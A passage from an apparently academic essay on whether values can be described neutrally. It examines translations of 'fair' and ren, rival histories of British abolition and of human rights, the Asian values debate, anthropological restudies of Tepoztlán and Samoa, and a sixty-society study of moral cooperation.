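The third line is the most important. It explains why a shopper in a Moroccan market, where the seller quotes each customer a different price, would sound ridiculous if he complained that the prices were unfair. In Wierzbicka's view, he and the seller have not accepted a common set of rules about prices. The line also applies to a story she takes from another writer about two friends in Australia. Ann, an Aboriginal woman with a sick child, asks Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Janet refuses because everyone has to buy food in the morning, and gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann regards Janet as a sister and thinks she has not behaved like one. A narrator who wrote that Janet was being fair would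 describe the quarrel in Janet's terms. With the explication, the narrator could tell Ann what Janet was thinking without asking Ann to agree with it.

Wierzbicka's explication of "fair" is quite close to the kind of analysis Elstein and Hurka recommend. The word "bad" appears both in the overall judgement and inside the description, and Wierzbicka says that the meaning of "fair" doesn't tell us which things are fair. The British prime minister David Cameron said in 2010 that "Fairness means giving people what they deserve", according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Keyword* entry on the word. Both Cameron and a socialist who rejected his definition could accept Wierzbicka's, so it seems to pass the test for a neutral description, but only by leaving out what the two of them disagree about. A foreigner who knew only the explication would understand why an English child was protesting but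 wouldn't know what to give her.

Wierzbicka's commentary is less neutral than her definition. She writes that her daughters used to tell her in Polish "to nie fair", borrowing the English word, and that she found the idea alien and, within a family, hurtful. She also claims that fairness can hardly guide people who lack the concept, meaning speakers of most other languages. This claim is much stronger than her definition supports.

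In *No word for fair?*, a 2009 post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman reports a dispute on this point involving the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. The journalist James Surowiecki argued that people in many countries play it similarly, and that Americans enjoy other people's failures without having a word for *Schadenfreude*. The economist Bart Wilson, who had drawn on Wierzbicka's work, replied that average offers ranged from 26 to 48 per cent of the money in different cultural settings, but that experimenters could produce nearly the same range among Americans, from 28 to 44 per cent, by changing the procedure. Liberman had seen no evidence that differences between languages affected how people played.

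Liberman also doubted part of Wierzbicka's history. She dates the modern concept to the eighteenth century or later, and thinks the phrase "fair play" is misleading as evidence of an earlier origin. Liberman found the phrase in writers born in the fifteenth century, who already applied it to conduct outside games. In a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, a frightened wolf asks a sheep whether it calls this fair play. Liberman took Wierzbicka's work seriously, but wanted a version of the argument that people could test by counting uses of words.

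### Translating *ren*

Confucius and his followers prized *ren*, and translators have never agreed on a word for it. In *The Dialogue between Confucianism and its Translations*, Kallio (2022) draws on his experience translating the Confucian classics into Finnish to describe the problem. The word's meaning changed over time. In two poems in the *Odes*, among the earliest texts to contain it, *ren* appears beside words for a handsome or gallant man. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, it is mostly a quality of mind suited to a knight who serves a ruler with self-mastery, hard work and loyalty. In the *Mencius*, named after a philosopher who lived about three generations later, it begins with love for one's parents and extends to one's peers.

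Each of the usual translations captures part of this:

| Translation | What it keeps | What it adds or loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Virtue" (James Legge, for the *Analects*) | *Ren* is an admirable quality of character | Loses which quality it is |
| "Goodness" (Arthur Waley) | The praise | Loses almost all the description, including loyalty and self-control |
| "Benevolence" (Legge, for the *Mencius*; D. C. Lau) | Care for other people | Adds goodwill towards people in general; loses the knight's duties |
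| "Humanity" or "humaneness" (Robert Eno; Irene Bloom) | A relation between human beings | Adds the idea of humankind as a whole |
| "Honourability" and "fraternality" (Kallio's Finnish words) | The bond and standards of a class | Loses the continuity of a single word, and the later universal sense |

Bloom explains her choice in Columbia University's *Three Confucian Values* by pointing to the written character, which combines the signs for "person" and "two". Kallio thinks the universal sense came much later. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that *ren* means caring about others, but these "others" are usually the ruler or one's peers. An old text in the Guodian corpus says that someone who loves his family but neglects worthy people has *ren* and lacks righteousness. This is puzzling if *ren* means "benevolence" or "humanity", but it makes sense if it means "kinship", as Kallio translates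 it. More than a thousand years after Mencius, Zhu Xi and other Song dynasty thinkers connected *ren* with the order of the universe. Their interpretation became the most influential, and Kallio warns translators against reading it back into the early texts, a mistake Skinner would have recognised.

Wierzbicka's method can show where translators disagree. This sketch of *ren* in the *Mencius* follows her style but is not one of her explications: "someone like this feels something good towards some other people; because of this, this someone wants to do good things for these people; many people think that it is good if someone is like this." A translator who prefers "humanity" would have to change "some other people" to "all people", and then find passages to support the change. The last line describes people's admiration for *ren* without recommending it. But the sketch omits the ruler, the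 parents and the knights, and adding them would require words such as "mother" that are not primes. Each book might also need its own sketch. Joachim Gentz, whom Kallio quotes, finds no consistent meaning of *ren* even within the *Analects*. Kallio thinks this is somewhat exaggerated, since the word refers to a virtue of knights in both books, but he admits that no single translation fits every passage.

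### Are "good" and "bad" universal?

Natural Semantic Metalanguage depends on its list of primes. If some language had no word for "bad", nobody could translate the explication of "That's not fair" exactly into it. Wierzbicka says that "good" is a prime and occurs as a word in all languages. Goddard is more cautious about the theory behind the list. He admits that people can dispute the assumption that every natural language contains a core able to express all its meanings, and proposes to build a system on that assumption and see how far it goes. Wierzbicka recalls in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* that research on Australian, Chinese, African and other languages led to a "radical expansion" of the list, which now has 65 items. The changes suggest that evidence can correct the list, but also that earlier versions were wrong or incomplete.

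Critics have looked for languages that lack one of the primes. In 1996 the linguist John Myhill used Biblical Hebrew to question whether "bad" belongs on the list. Such cases are hard to settle because words often have several meanings. In Yankunytjatjara, an Aboriginal language of central Australia, one verb can mean both "hear" and "think". A supporter of the theory will say that the verb has two meanings, one of which is the prime, while a critic will say that the speakers have a single broader idea. The same dispute could arise over "bad" if a people described both rotten meat and wicked men with one word. Supporters need evidence from grammar or usage that the meanings are separate, because otherwise no language could count against the theory.

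Even if every language has a word for "good", we may learn very little from the word about what its speakers value. Nietzsche's aristocrats and the people who resented them applied "good" to nearly opposite qualities. To find out what a people value, anthropologists still have to collect examples of good and bad behaviour.

Analysts may also disagree about what to put in an explication. Wierzbicka reached hers for "fair" by working through examples, many from a large corpus of English, and judging what each implied. She left out the idea that everyone who cooperates should benefit because she thought it might belong to social contract philosophy rather than to the word, but another linguist could reasonably have included it. Her account of "justice" conflicts with *The Cambridge Dictionary of Philosophy*, which defines it as each person getting what they are due. She thinks this wrongly implies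 rewards for good deeds, and her explication mentions only the punishment of wrongdoers and help for those they have wronged. Native speakers disagree too. One Swedish reader of Liberman's post thought *rättvis* meant exactly the same as "fair". Another said that the noun *rättvisa* meant "justice", and that this had caused trouble for the Swedish translator of John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness", who settled on a word closer to "reasonableness".

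A useful test would be to have several analysts explicate the same word separately, using the same sentences, and compare the results. Wierzbicka's chapter on "fair" reports no such test, so her explication is best regarded as one linguist's careful hypothesis, which others can check against examples.

### Which claims translation supports

Translation strongly supports the selection claim. Every translation of *ren* leaves something out, and so does the explication of "fair", even though it uses a dozen lines for one word. Translation's support for the evaluation claim is weaker. A single English word for a foreign value usually adds an English judgement, as "benevolence" does, but a longer report can attribute the judgement to the people who made it. This is a reason to distrust short translations, but it is far from showing that every account contains its author's values.

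Kallio is obviously partisan when he writes that the "petty people", whom Confucians contrasted with the gentleman, "can be identified today among the supporters of populist parties". But a supporter of such a party could ignore the remark and still accept what Kallio says about *ren* in the *Mencius*, so it doesn't show that his translation is partisan too. Asad argued that powerful languages distort weaker ones, which is a more serious danger, though he also thought that translators could resist it.

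The claim that translations cannot be ranked fits the evidence worst. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what was not *juste*, and his English translator wrote "not fair". Wierzbicka points out that the children mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, as well as cheating at games and giving someone a smaller piece of cake. English speakers would call stealing wrong, but it would be odd to call it unfair. "Not right" is the better translation here because it fits all the children's answers, and this holds whatever one's own moral views. For *ren* in the *Analects*, where "virtue" and "honourability" each fit some passages, the evidence may not show which translation is better.

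## Whether evidence can decide between rival histories of a value

A historian who wants to explain why a whole country came to value something new can't check her explanation against passages of text, as a translator can check a word. Her explanation will also probably flatter some people and embarrass others. Historians have described Britain's abolition of the slave trade both as a victory of conscience and as a matter of business, and have dated human rights both to the eighteenth century and to the 1970s. Because the two sides in each dispute accept nearly all the same events, it is easier to see how much of their disagreement is about causes, which evidence can test, and how much is about the way the events are made into a story.

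### Conscience or sugar

Nobody disputes the outline of abolition. British ships carried roughly three million Africans into slavery. In 1791 the House of Commons voted down a motion to end the trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. An act of 1833 freed the slaves in most British colonies, but it gave their owners £20 million and made the freed people keep working for them as "apprentices". The apprenticeships ended in 1838.

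Thomas Clarkson, who had spent years collecting evidence against the slave trade, published the first history of its abolition in 1808. He included a map showing earlier opponents of slavery as streams that join into rivers. In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky placed England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. Reginald Coupland, the leading British authority of the 1930s, told much the same story. According to *Does Decline Make Sense?* (Ryden, 2003), Coupland thought Britain had needed its slave colonies more than ever after it lost America. On this view, the abolitionists persuaded the country to act against its own interest.

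Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian and later prime minister, accused this school of having "sacrificed scholarship to sentimentality". In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable. The first British planters had good soil and a protected home market, but Britain acquired more sugar islands in 1763, which increased the supply. The American War of Independence then cut the islands off from their usual food imports, and 15,000 slaves died of famine in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787. After the war, Britain traded profitably with an independent America, which suggested that it didn't need a closed empire. Williams wrote that "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", because by then the planters were growing more sugar than their protected market could absorb, and a ban on importing slaves would limit the crop.

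*Eric Williams (1987)*, a review article in *History and Theory*, credits Williams with breaking a century-long habit of presenting abolition as a moral victory. His version also became popular. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found it in Air Jamaica's magazine, where passengers could read that slavery ended "when the sugar industry began to decline", with no mention of abolitionists. Williams developed the book from his 1938 Oxford thesis, but capitalism seems to have entered his account later. Brandon, in *From Williams’s Thesis to Williams Thesis*, points out that the word "capitalism" doesn't appear in the thesis.

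### What the trade figures refuted

*British Capitalism and Caribbean Slavery (2009)* separates four claims in Williams's book: that slavery produced racism, not the reverse; that the slave colonies caused the Industrial Revolution, or at least contributed greatly to it; that these colonies declined after the American War of Independence; and that economic motives ended the slave trade and then slavery. The American historian Seymour Drescher attacked the third claim in *Econocide* (1977) using overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also used. If the sugar colonies were declining, their trade with Britain should have shrunk.

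Britain's trade with the West Indies grew. A table in Macmillan's *Britain’s Atlantic and Asian Empires* puts average yearly imports from the islands at £3,222,000 in 1772–73 and £4,045,000 in 1789–90, a rise from 43 to 45 per cent of everything Britain imported from Asia, Africa and America. Drescher found that the islands' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and that its long decline began well after the ban on the slave trade. Planters were also buying more people. Customs records that Sheridan (1983) compiled for Jamaica show 84,441 slaves arriving in the 1780s, with one year missing, and 143,825 in the 1790s, not counting those smuggled in. Planters would hardly have bought so many if they had expected sugar to fail. Drescher concluded that Britain had damaged a thriving part of its own economy, which is what his title, *Econocide*, means.

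These figures refute the claim that the slave colonies as a whole had been shrinking since the American war. Whether the colonies were becoming less important is less clear, because it depends on what they are compared with. The West Indian share in Macmillan's table rises only because imports from North America fell by about a third. If North America is left out of both totals, the share falls from 58 to 53 per cent, since trade with the East Indies grew faster. Sugar was also a fairly small industry by British standards. Daunton (2023) reproduces estimates of value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of its materials. In 1805 this was £5.4 million for West Indian sugar, compared with £7.6 million for sheep farming, £10.5 million for cotton textiles and £14.7 million for iron. "Econocide" therefore seems too strong a word.

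Ryden has also revived a narrower version of the decline. He noticed that Williams and Drescher had both used London sugar prices, which were rising. Suppose a barrel of sugar sells in London for £10 in peacetime and £13 in wartime. If shipping has gone up from £2 to £5, the planter still receives £8, and if the goods he buys have doubled in price, that £8 buys half as much. One West Indian agent complained that British goods cost twice what they had twenty years earlier. Ryden therefore took prices from Jamaica and adjusted them for inflation. These adjusted prices fell over the eighteenth century, and fell sharply after a short boom during the Haitian Revolution. Jamaica's imports of slaves also dropped, to 66,385 between 1801 and 1808, although the ban was in force for most of 1808.

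Ryden and Drescher can both be right about the numbers. Overproduction means growing more sugar for less money, so trade could expand while planters went bankrupt. Neither Williams nor Drescher had worked out what a planter really earned from his sugar, which would have shown this.

### Why people acted

Even if Ryden is right about prices, he has shown only that the planters were in trouble. Williams's fourth claim is about motives, and a planter's debts would not by themselves give a Member of Parliament a reason to vote for abolition. What politicians said is unreliable evidence of their motives. People who act from interest often talk about conscience, and the abolitionists may have done the opposite. In 1806 they promoted a bill to stop British merchants supplying slaves to foreign colonies, and presented it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in wartime. The historian Roger Anstey argued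 that they were hiding a humanitarian aim because they expected an appeal to the national interest to win more votes.

The actions of ordinary people are better evidence. In a later book, Drescher reports that two-thirds of the eligible men of Manchester signed the town's first petition against the slave trade, in December 1787. Almost 1.5 million people petitioned for emancipation in 1833, and the signatures of 187,000 women filled a roll nearly half a mile long. It is hard to see what most of them stood to gain. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that economic interest, in any ordinary sense, can't explain this support, but adds that Drescher says nothing specific about how public opinion affected legislation.

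That leaves room for a different economic explanation. David Eltis, a historian of the slave trade, accepts that abolition was bad for the economy, and estimates that Britain spent £12 million between 1816 and 1865 trying to suppress other countries' slave trades. But he points out that employers' ideas about work had changed. Earlier writers had wanted low wages and harsh laws to keep the poor industrious, and some had even proposed enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers were starting to think that people would work harder for higher wages if there were things they wanted to buy. If this made slavery look backward, capitalism did help to end it, though not in the way Williams described. The trade figures don't count against this account. Nor do they test Williams's claim that slavery helped to finance British industry, which needs separate evidence.

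Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) asks why some people in Britain began to organise against slavery in the 1780s, when many had disliked it long before then and done nothing. Coupland and Williams had both largely passed over this question. Brown's answer centres on the American Revolution. Colonists accused Britain of forcing the slave trade on them, and their critics replied, as Samuel Johnson did, that the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers. Slavery became a test of which side deserved to govern. After losing the war, Britons had a new reason to show that their empire was virtuous. Some Evangelicals also hoped that a popular moral cause would make serious religion respectable.

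The "moral capital" of the title is the credit that people and nations earn by opposing slavery. Wanting such credit is neither pure compassion nor a wish for profit. An explanation based on this motive can be tested, because it predicts that people would act when their reputation was in question, not simply when they learned how slaves suffered. The timing fits Brown's account well but Coupland's less well, since attributing the campaign to an awakened conscience leaves open why this happened when it did.

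Other historians emphasise the role of the enslaved. C. L. R. James published *The Black Jacobins*, his history of the Haitian Revolution, in 1938, and Williams gave a late chapter of his own book to slave resistance. More recently, Claudius Fergus has argued that fear of another Saint-Domingue helped to turn British politicians against the trade. This corrects the kind of silence Trouillot complained of, but it is also a causal claim, and the evidence for it is uneven. The Saint-Domingue rising began in August 1791, after the Commons had rejected abolition. In April 1792 the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and defenders of slavery blamed the abolitionists for the bloodshed. Both sides could therefore use the revolt in their arguments, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. The case that resistance influenced Parliament is stronger for emancipation.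 Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the emancipation act in August 1833.

A historian weighing all this might write that many Britons came to disapprove of the trade, that the loss of America gave them a reason to act on their disapproval, that low prices weakened the planters, and that revolts made slavery look dangerous. Admirers of Coupland and admirers of Williams could accept each claim, though they would argue about how much each cause mattered. They would still tell different stories, mainly because they would end them in different places. A book that stops in 1838 describes a liberation, while one that continues for a few more decades will include the hundreds of thousands of indentured Indian labourers who went to work on plantations in Trinidad and Guiana. Writers still use the story politically. *Capitalism and Slavery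 revisited*, an article in a British socialist journal, praises Williams for revealing how many heroes of the British ruling class, including Nelson and Wellington, were implicated in slavery or its defence.

### Three beginnings for human rights

The dispute about human rights appears to be about when they began. Lynn Hunt, an American historian of France, dates them to the second half of the eighteenth century. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she argues that novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* and Rousseau's *Julie*, taught readers to imagine that servants and young women had inner lives like their own. Readers who had wept over Clarissa found it harder to accept that a court could break a man's bones to make him confess. Campaigns against judicial torture followed in the 1760s, and in 1789 the French declared that men are born equal in rights. Protestants,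 Jews and free men of colour could then ask why the declaration did not cover them.

Samuel Moyn, an American intellectual historian, thinks this is the history of a different idea. In *The Last Utopia* (2010), he argues that the "rights of man" belonged to citizens, who claimed them to found or remake a state. Human rights, as Moyn uses the term, protect people from states, including their own, and rest on an authority above any state. The Universal Declaration of 1948 attracted little attention at first, and anticolonial leaders mostly wanted independence. Moyn dates the breakthrough to the 1970s, when many people had lost faith in socialism and in the new nations. In 1977 Jimmy Carter brought human rights into American foreign policy, Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the *New York Times* printed the phrase "human rights" nearly five times as often as in any earlier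 year.

The German sociologist Hans Joas focuses on a feeling more than on laws or movements. *The Sacredness of the Person* (2011) describes how people came to feel that every human being is sacred. Joas takes his sense of "sacred" from Émile Durkheim: people find a sacred thing's worth self-evident and react with horror when anyone violates it. He finds this feeling in the campaigns against torture and slavery and in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and he denies that it came from Christianity alone or the Enlightenment alone. He also disagrees with Foucault about punishment, because he thinks reformers rejected torture when they began to see the criminal as a person too.

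| Account | What it means by "human rights" | When they appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Equal rights that people think everyone obviously has | The 1760s to 1789 | Evidence that opponents of torture had not learned the new sympathy |
| Moyn | A movement that appeals over the heads of states | The 1970s | A large earlier movement of the same kind |
| Joas | A conviction that each person is sacred | From the eighteenth century, in stages | Evidence that reformers cared about order or cost and not about persons |

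Much of the disagreement between Hunt and Moyn disappears once their claims include their definitions of "human rights". Eighteenth-century readers could have acquired a new sympathy almost two centuries before an international movement emerged. Someone who insists that Hunt and Moyn can't both be right is probably using the term in two senses.

Each account also makes causal claims that evidence can weaken. Thomas Jefferson thought the novelist Laurence Sterne gave the best course in morality ever written, yet he owned slaves all his life. Reading novels evidently wasn't enough to stop him, though Hunt doesn't claim that novels were enough. The evidence against Moyn's description of the decades before 1970 is stronger. In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), Steven Jensen shows that newly independent states, especially Jamaica, pushed human rights at the United Nations in the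 1960s. Jamaica proposed making 1968 an international year for human rights. Moyn can reply that diplomacy isn't a mass movement, but it is now harder for him to say that former colonies cared only about sovereignty.

Hunt and Moyn also disagree about whether the events of 1789 helped to cause those of 1977. There is some evidence of a connection. The first article of the Universal Declaration closely echoes that of the French Declaration, and Peter Benenson quoted the Universal Declaration in the newspaper appeal that launched Amnesty in 1961. Moyn could answer, much as Skinner would, that people can borrow old words to do something new. The words seem to have carried over while their purpose changed, and a historian who reports only one of these gives a misleading impression by McCullagh's test.

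Choosing a definition can still be political. A broad definition of human rights gives today's campaigners a long and distinguished history, while a narrow one makes their cause look recent and perhaps temporary. Evidence can't show that either definition is correct, but it can show whether an author has kept to hers. Readers can object if she defines human rights broadly to find them in 1789 and then credits the people of 1789 with the aims of Amnesty International.

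### Asian values

In the early 1990s some Asian governments argued that human rights, at least as Western countries understood them, did not suit Asia. The best-known advocate was Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades. He told *Foreign Affairs* in 1994 that people in the East see an individual as a member of a family, and the family as part of a wider society, and that they put good order first. Supporters of this view cited Confucian teaching on loyalty and duty, and the fast growth of economies under firm government.

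The Indian economist Amartya Sen replied in a 1997 lecture, "Human Rights and Asian Values", with different evidence from the same traditions. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius said to tell him the truth even if it offends him. The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, told his subjects in edicts carved on stone to honour one another's sects. Another emperor, Akbar, was defending religious tolerance in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Sen acknowledged that Kautilya, an Indian writer on statecraft, had little interest in anyone's freedom, but pointed out that Plato and Augustine weren't liberals either.

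Sen selected his examples as freely as Lee's supporters did, but he had less to prove. If the claim is that Asian traditions value order above freedom, a few important exceptions refute it, and Sen produced them. If he had claimed that Asian traditions were liberal, Kautilya would have been a counterexample. Lee could claim instead that most people in East Asia put order first. This might be true, but the views of sages and emperors are poor evidence of what most people value. Ashoka's edicts show what a ruler wanted his subjects to value, and the tolerance he granted was less than a right because he could withdraw it.

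The argument about growth was easier to test. Sen said comparisons across many countries showed no general tendency for authoritarian governments to produce faster growth. He also said Singapore's success had known causes, such as schooling and openness to trade, which didn't require repression.

Asians also disagreed with each other. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident and future president, answered Lee in *Foreign Affairs* later in 1994. He quoted Mencius to show that Confucians had long held that people may overthrow a bad king. A description of Confucian values that Lee accepted and Kim rejected would not meet the standard for neutrality, even though both men came from the region it described.

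### Histories that lead to the historian

Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, named the fault that people most often find in histories like these. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), he criticised English historians for siding with Protestants and Whigs, the party that had stood for Parliament against the crown, and for making the past into "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Such historians divide people of the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. Butterfield objected that this gets causes wrong. Neither Martin Luther nor the Pope wanted religious liberty. It came out of a long conflict between their followers, and neither side had planned that outcome. Butterfield thought the error usually entered when historians shortened the story, because a short account makes it easy to keep the ancestors of the present and drop everyone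 else.

Clarkson's map of streams is a nearly perfect example of this mistake, and Coupland's history is only slightly less so. Williams reversed the moral but made a related mistake. He saw that abolition suited an industrial economy and concluded that the economy's needs had produced it, inferring the cause from the result. Christopher Leslie Brown mostly avoids the problem because he keeps asking how things might have gone differently. Histories of resistance can also make this mistake if they treat every rebel as an early campaigner for universal freedom. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities of people who had escaped slavery and their descendants, fought hard for their own freedom. But when they made peace with the British in 1739, they agreed to return later runaways, so they can't have been fighting to free everyone.

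Hunt is more exposed to the charge than Moyn, because in her account each new group's claim follows from the logic of the last, and the story leads towards what she and most of her readers believe. But she records the reversals too, and asking where a present belief came from isn't a fault unless the historian assumes that people in the past were aiming at it. Moyn wrote partly to stop campaigners from claiming predecessors. He runs the opposite risk of judging earlier movements by whether they resemble the movement of the 1970s, and so still measuring the past by something recent. Joas says openly that he wants his history to strengthen readers' commitment to human rights. Readers can easily allow for that aim, though they should probably check his account of the prison reformers with particular care. Sen also looked for predecessors, but he needed only to show that they existed, not that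 history was moving towards their views.

Butterfield's own record shows how hard the habit is to avoid. As Carr pointed out, in 1944, during the war, Butterfield published *The Englishman and His History*, which praised the Whig tradition for its part in English liberty.

### How much of the no-ranking claim survives

The claim that evidence can't rank rival histories fails for several of these accounts. Nobody can now defend the story that Britain gave up its slave colonies after thirty years of shrinking trade. The claim that Asian traditions uniformly favor obedience is no easier to defend. In both cases the evidence undermined the larger narrative as well as a single factual claim. If the colonies were still growing, Britain can't have given them up because they were an economic burden, and a historian who wants to keep capitalism at the center of the story has to give it a different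 role, as Eltis did.

A defender of the claim can point out that the argument about decline has continued since 1944. But historians have moved from asking whether trade was shrinking to asking whether planters' real incomes were falling, a narrower question that better price series could settle. They may never settle how much of the 1807 vote was due to fear, reputation or compassion, because too few voters left honest evidence of their reasons. That gap in the sources doesn't show that no evidence could have decided the matter, and new letters might still help.

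Hunt and Moyn give less support than they seem to for the claim that evidence cannot decide between rival histories of a value. Where they mean different things by "human rights", their dates answer different questions, so being unable to say which date is better doesn't show that the evidence fails to decide between rival accounts.

The claim does hold for some disagreements about endings and verdicts. Suppose two historians agree on every cause of abolition, and on the £20 million, the petitions and the ships from India. One ends her history in 1838 and calls it a triumph. The other ends decades later and calls it a change in the method of exploitation. Each could include the other's facts and keep her own verdict. Evidence would count against either of them if she hid those facts, but once both have reported everything, they disagree only about how much credit a country deserves for stopping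 a crime it had profited from. That is a moral question, which may have a better and a worse answer, but historians won't be able to settle it with trade figures.

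## Whether anthropologists agree about what a people values

An anthropologist can sometimes check an earlier account of what a people values by going to the same village and talking to some of the same people. Historians cannot do this with the Members of Parliament who voted against the slave trade in 1807. Anthropologists call such a return visit a restudy. The two best-known restudies are discouraging, because in each case the second anthropologist seemed to describe a different people.

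### Tepoztlán

Robert Redfield, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, worked in the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1926 and 1927. His 1930 book describes the village's festivals, songs, cures and neighbourhood chapels, and presents the villagers as people who shared a tradition and lived fairly contentedly by it. Oscar Lewis arrived in 1943 with a team of assistants and studied the village for much longer. His *Life in a Mexican Village: Tepoztlán Restudied* (1951) describes widespread envy and distrust among villagers who quarrelled over land and politics and were reluctant to cooperate. The village had changed between the two studies, but Lewis thought this explained only part of the difference.

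Redfield replied in *The Little Community* (1955) that each book had a hidden question. His own was "What do these people enjoy?", and Lewis's was "What do these people suffer from?" He accepted that an investigator's interests and values influence what goes into a description. Lewis answered that suffering was the more important subject, because it shows where a society is in conflict and how it may change.

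Redfield's explanation accounts for a good deal, but not everything. A woman can look forward to carnival all year and also suspect that her neighbour envies her cow, and a reader who knows both facts understands her values better than a reader who knows only one. But whether the villagers willingly helped one another is a single question, and for any given year one answer is more accurate than the other. Redfield also knew about some of the violence at first hand, since fighting around the village in 1927 led him to move his family to Mexico City. If learning about the violence changes a reader's impression of how contented the village was, then by McCullagh's test leaving it out made the book unfair.

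### Samoa

The argument about Samoa was angrier. Margaret Mead, a student of Franz Boas, was 23 when she went to American Samoa in 1925 to find out whether adolescence is difficult everywhere. *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) reported that it was fairly easy there. Mead wrote that girls grew up in large households, where no single relationship mattered too much, and that many had casual love affairs before they married. She ended the book with advice for Americans about raising children. Clifford thought it was typical of ethnography to use one people as a lesson for another in this way.

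Derek Freeman, a New Zealander who had first lived in Western Samoa in the 1940s, published *Margaret Mead and Samoa* in 1983, five years after Mead's death. The book described Samoans as strict parents and fierce competitors for rank, who prized virginity and had high rates of assault and rape. He later argued that two young women had hoaxed Mead by joking about nights with boys. One of the women, by then elderly, said the same on film.

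Other researchers have since checked both accounts. Lowell Holmes, who had already worked in Mead's main village in 1954, thought she was largely right about adolescence, although he found more rivalry than she had reported. Martin Orans read her field notes for *Not Even Wrong* (1996) and found no good evidence that her conclusions came from a hoax. But he also thought many of her general claims were too vague for any evidence to refute, hence his title. Paul Shankman, in *The Trashing of Margaret Mead* (2009), found that Freeman had used his evidence selectively, and he later reported that the woman's full interviews did not support the hoax story.

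These checks cast serious doubt on Freeman's claim that Mead was hoaxed, and only somewhat less on Mead's generalisations. They also suggest why the two descriptions of Samoan values differed so much. Mead spent much of her time with girls, while Freeman held a chiefly title and spent much of his with chiefs. Samoans honoured virginity in public, especially in the ceremonial role of the *taupou*, a high chief's virgin daughter or kinswoman, and some of them had discreet affairs in private. Mead wrote about the *taupou* too. A chief and a girl could both have accepted a statement that attributed the ideal to the people who upheld it and the affairs to the people who had them, but they would have had more trouble accepting one about what Samoans as a whole value.

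In 1983 members of the American Anthropological Association voted for a motion that called Derek Freeman's book *Margaret Mead and Samoa* unscientific and misleading. Some of them may have been right about the book, but a vote is a poor way to find out what Samoans value. Martin Orans did more to settle the matter by reading Mead's field notes.

### Praise for cooperation in sixty societies

Researchers can avoid relying on any single ethnographer by comparing hundreds of them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) did this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test a theory they call morality-as-cooperation. The theory holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together, and that game theory can identify those problems. They derived seven kinds of behaviour from it: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors,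 dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's possessions. Bravery is included because a display of strength can settle a dispute without a destructive fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as good.

Curry and colleagues took their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive in which professional indexers label the paragraphs of ethnographies by subject. They used 60 societies that the archive's staff had drawn at random within world regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They collected every paragraph indexed under ethics or norms and searched the rest by keyword, which gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

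Two of the authors read all the paragraphs and decided whether each one showed that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found relevant material in 1,426. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those paragraphs independently. This coder agreed with the authors on 87 per cent of the decisions, but most decisions were that a behaviour was absent, so some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.58 overall, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call 0.58 moderate. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything, and ended with 962 observations.

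| Behaviour | Kappa before discussion | Paragraphs treating it as good | Paragraphs treating it as bad | Societies, out of 60, where coders found it praised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 0.52 | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 0.47 | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 0.66 | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 0.65 | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 0.56 | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 0.14 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
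| Respecting property | 0.75 | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The only negative case came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open stealing because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuukese approved of respect for property. Curry and colleagues concluded that the seven behaviours are plausible candidates for universal moral rules.

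This is good evidence against the extreme view that any behaviour praised in one society is condemned in another. The coders disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable, so further argument about particular paragraphs would probably not change the main result. The evidence is weakest for the division of disputed goods. The independent coder counted general praise for sharing, while the researchers wanted cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The archive contained a lot of praise for generosity, but the researchers excluded it because they often couldn't tell whether the generous person was helping kin, friends or strangers. They needed that distinction for their theory, though the people who praised generosity may not have cared about it.

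The coding instructions also counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. But "loyalty" is a thick word, and it may be the ethnographer's own. She could describe the same young men as loyal to their uncles or as obeying them for fear of losing an inheritance. The coders would record the first description as approval of helping kin, but might record nothing for the second. Some of the 961 positive observations may therefore reflect approval built into English words. However, the coders also looked for words of condemnation, and the authors say that they would have noticed a people who were explicitly indifferent to one of the behaviours.

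### What the sixty-society study leaves open

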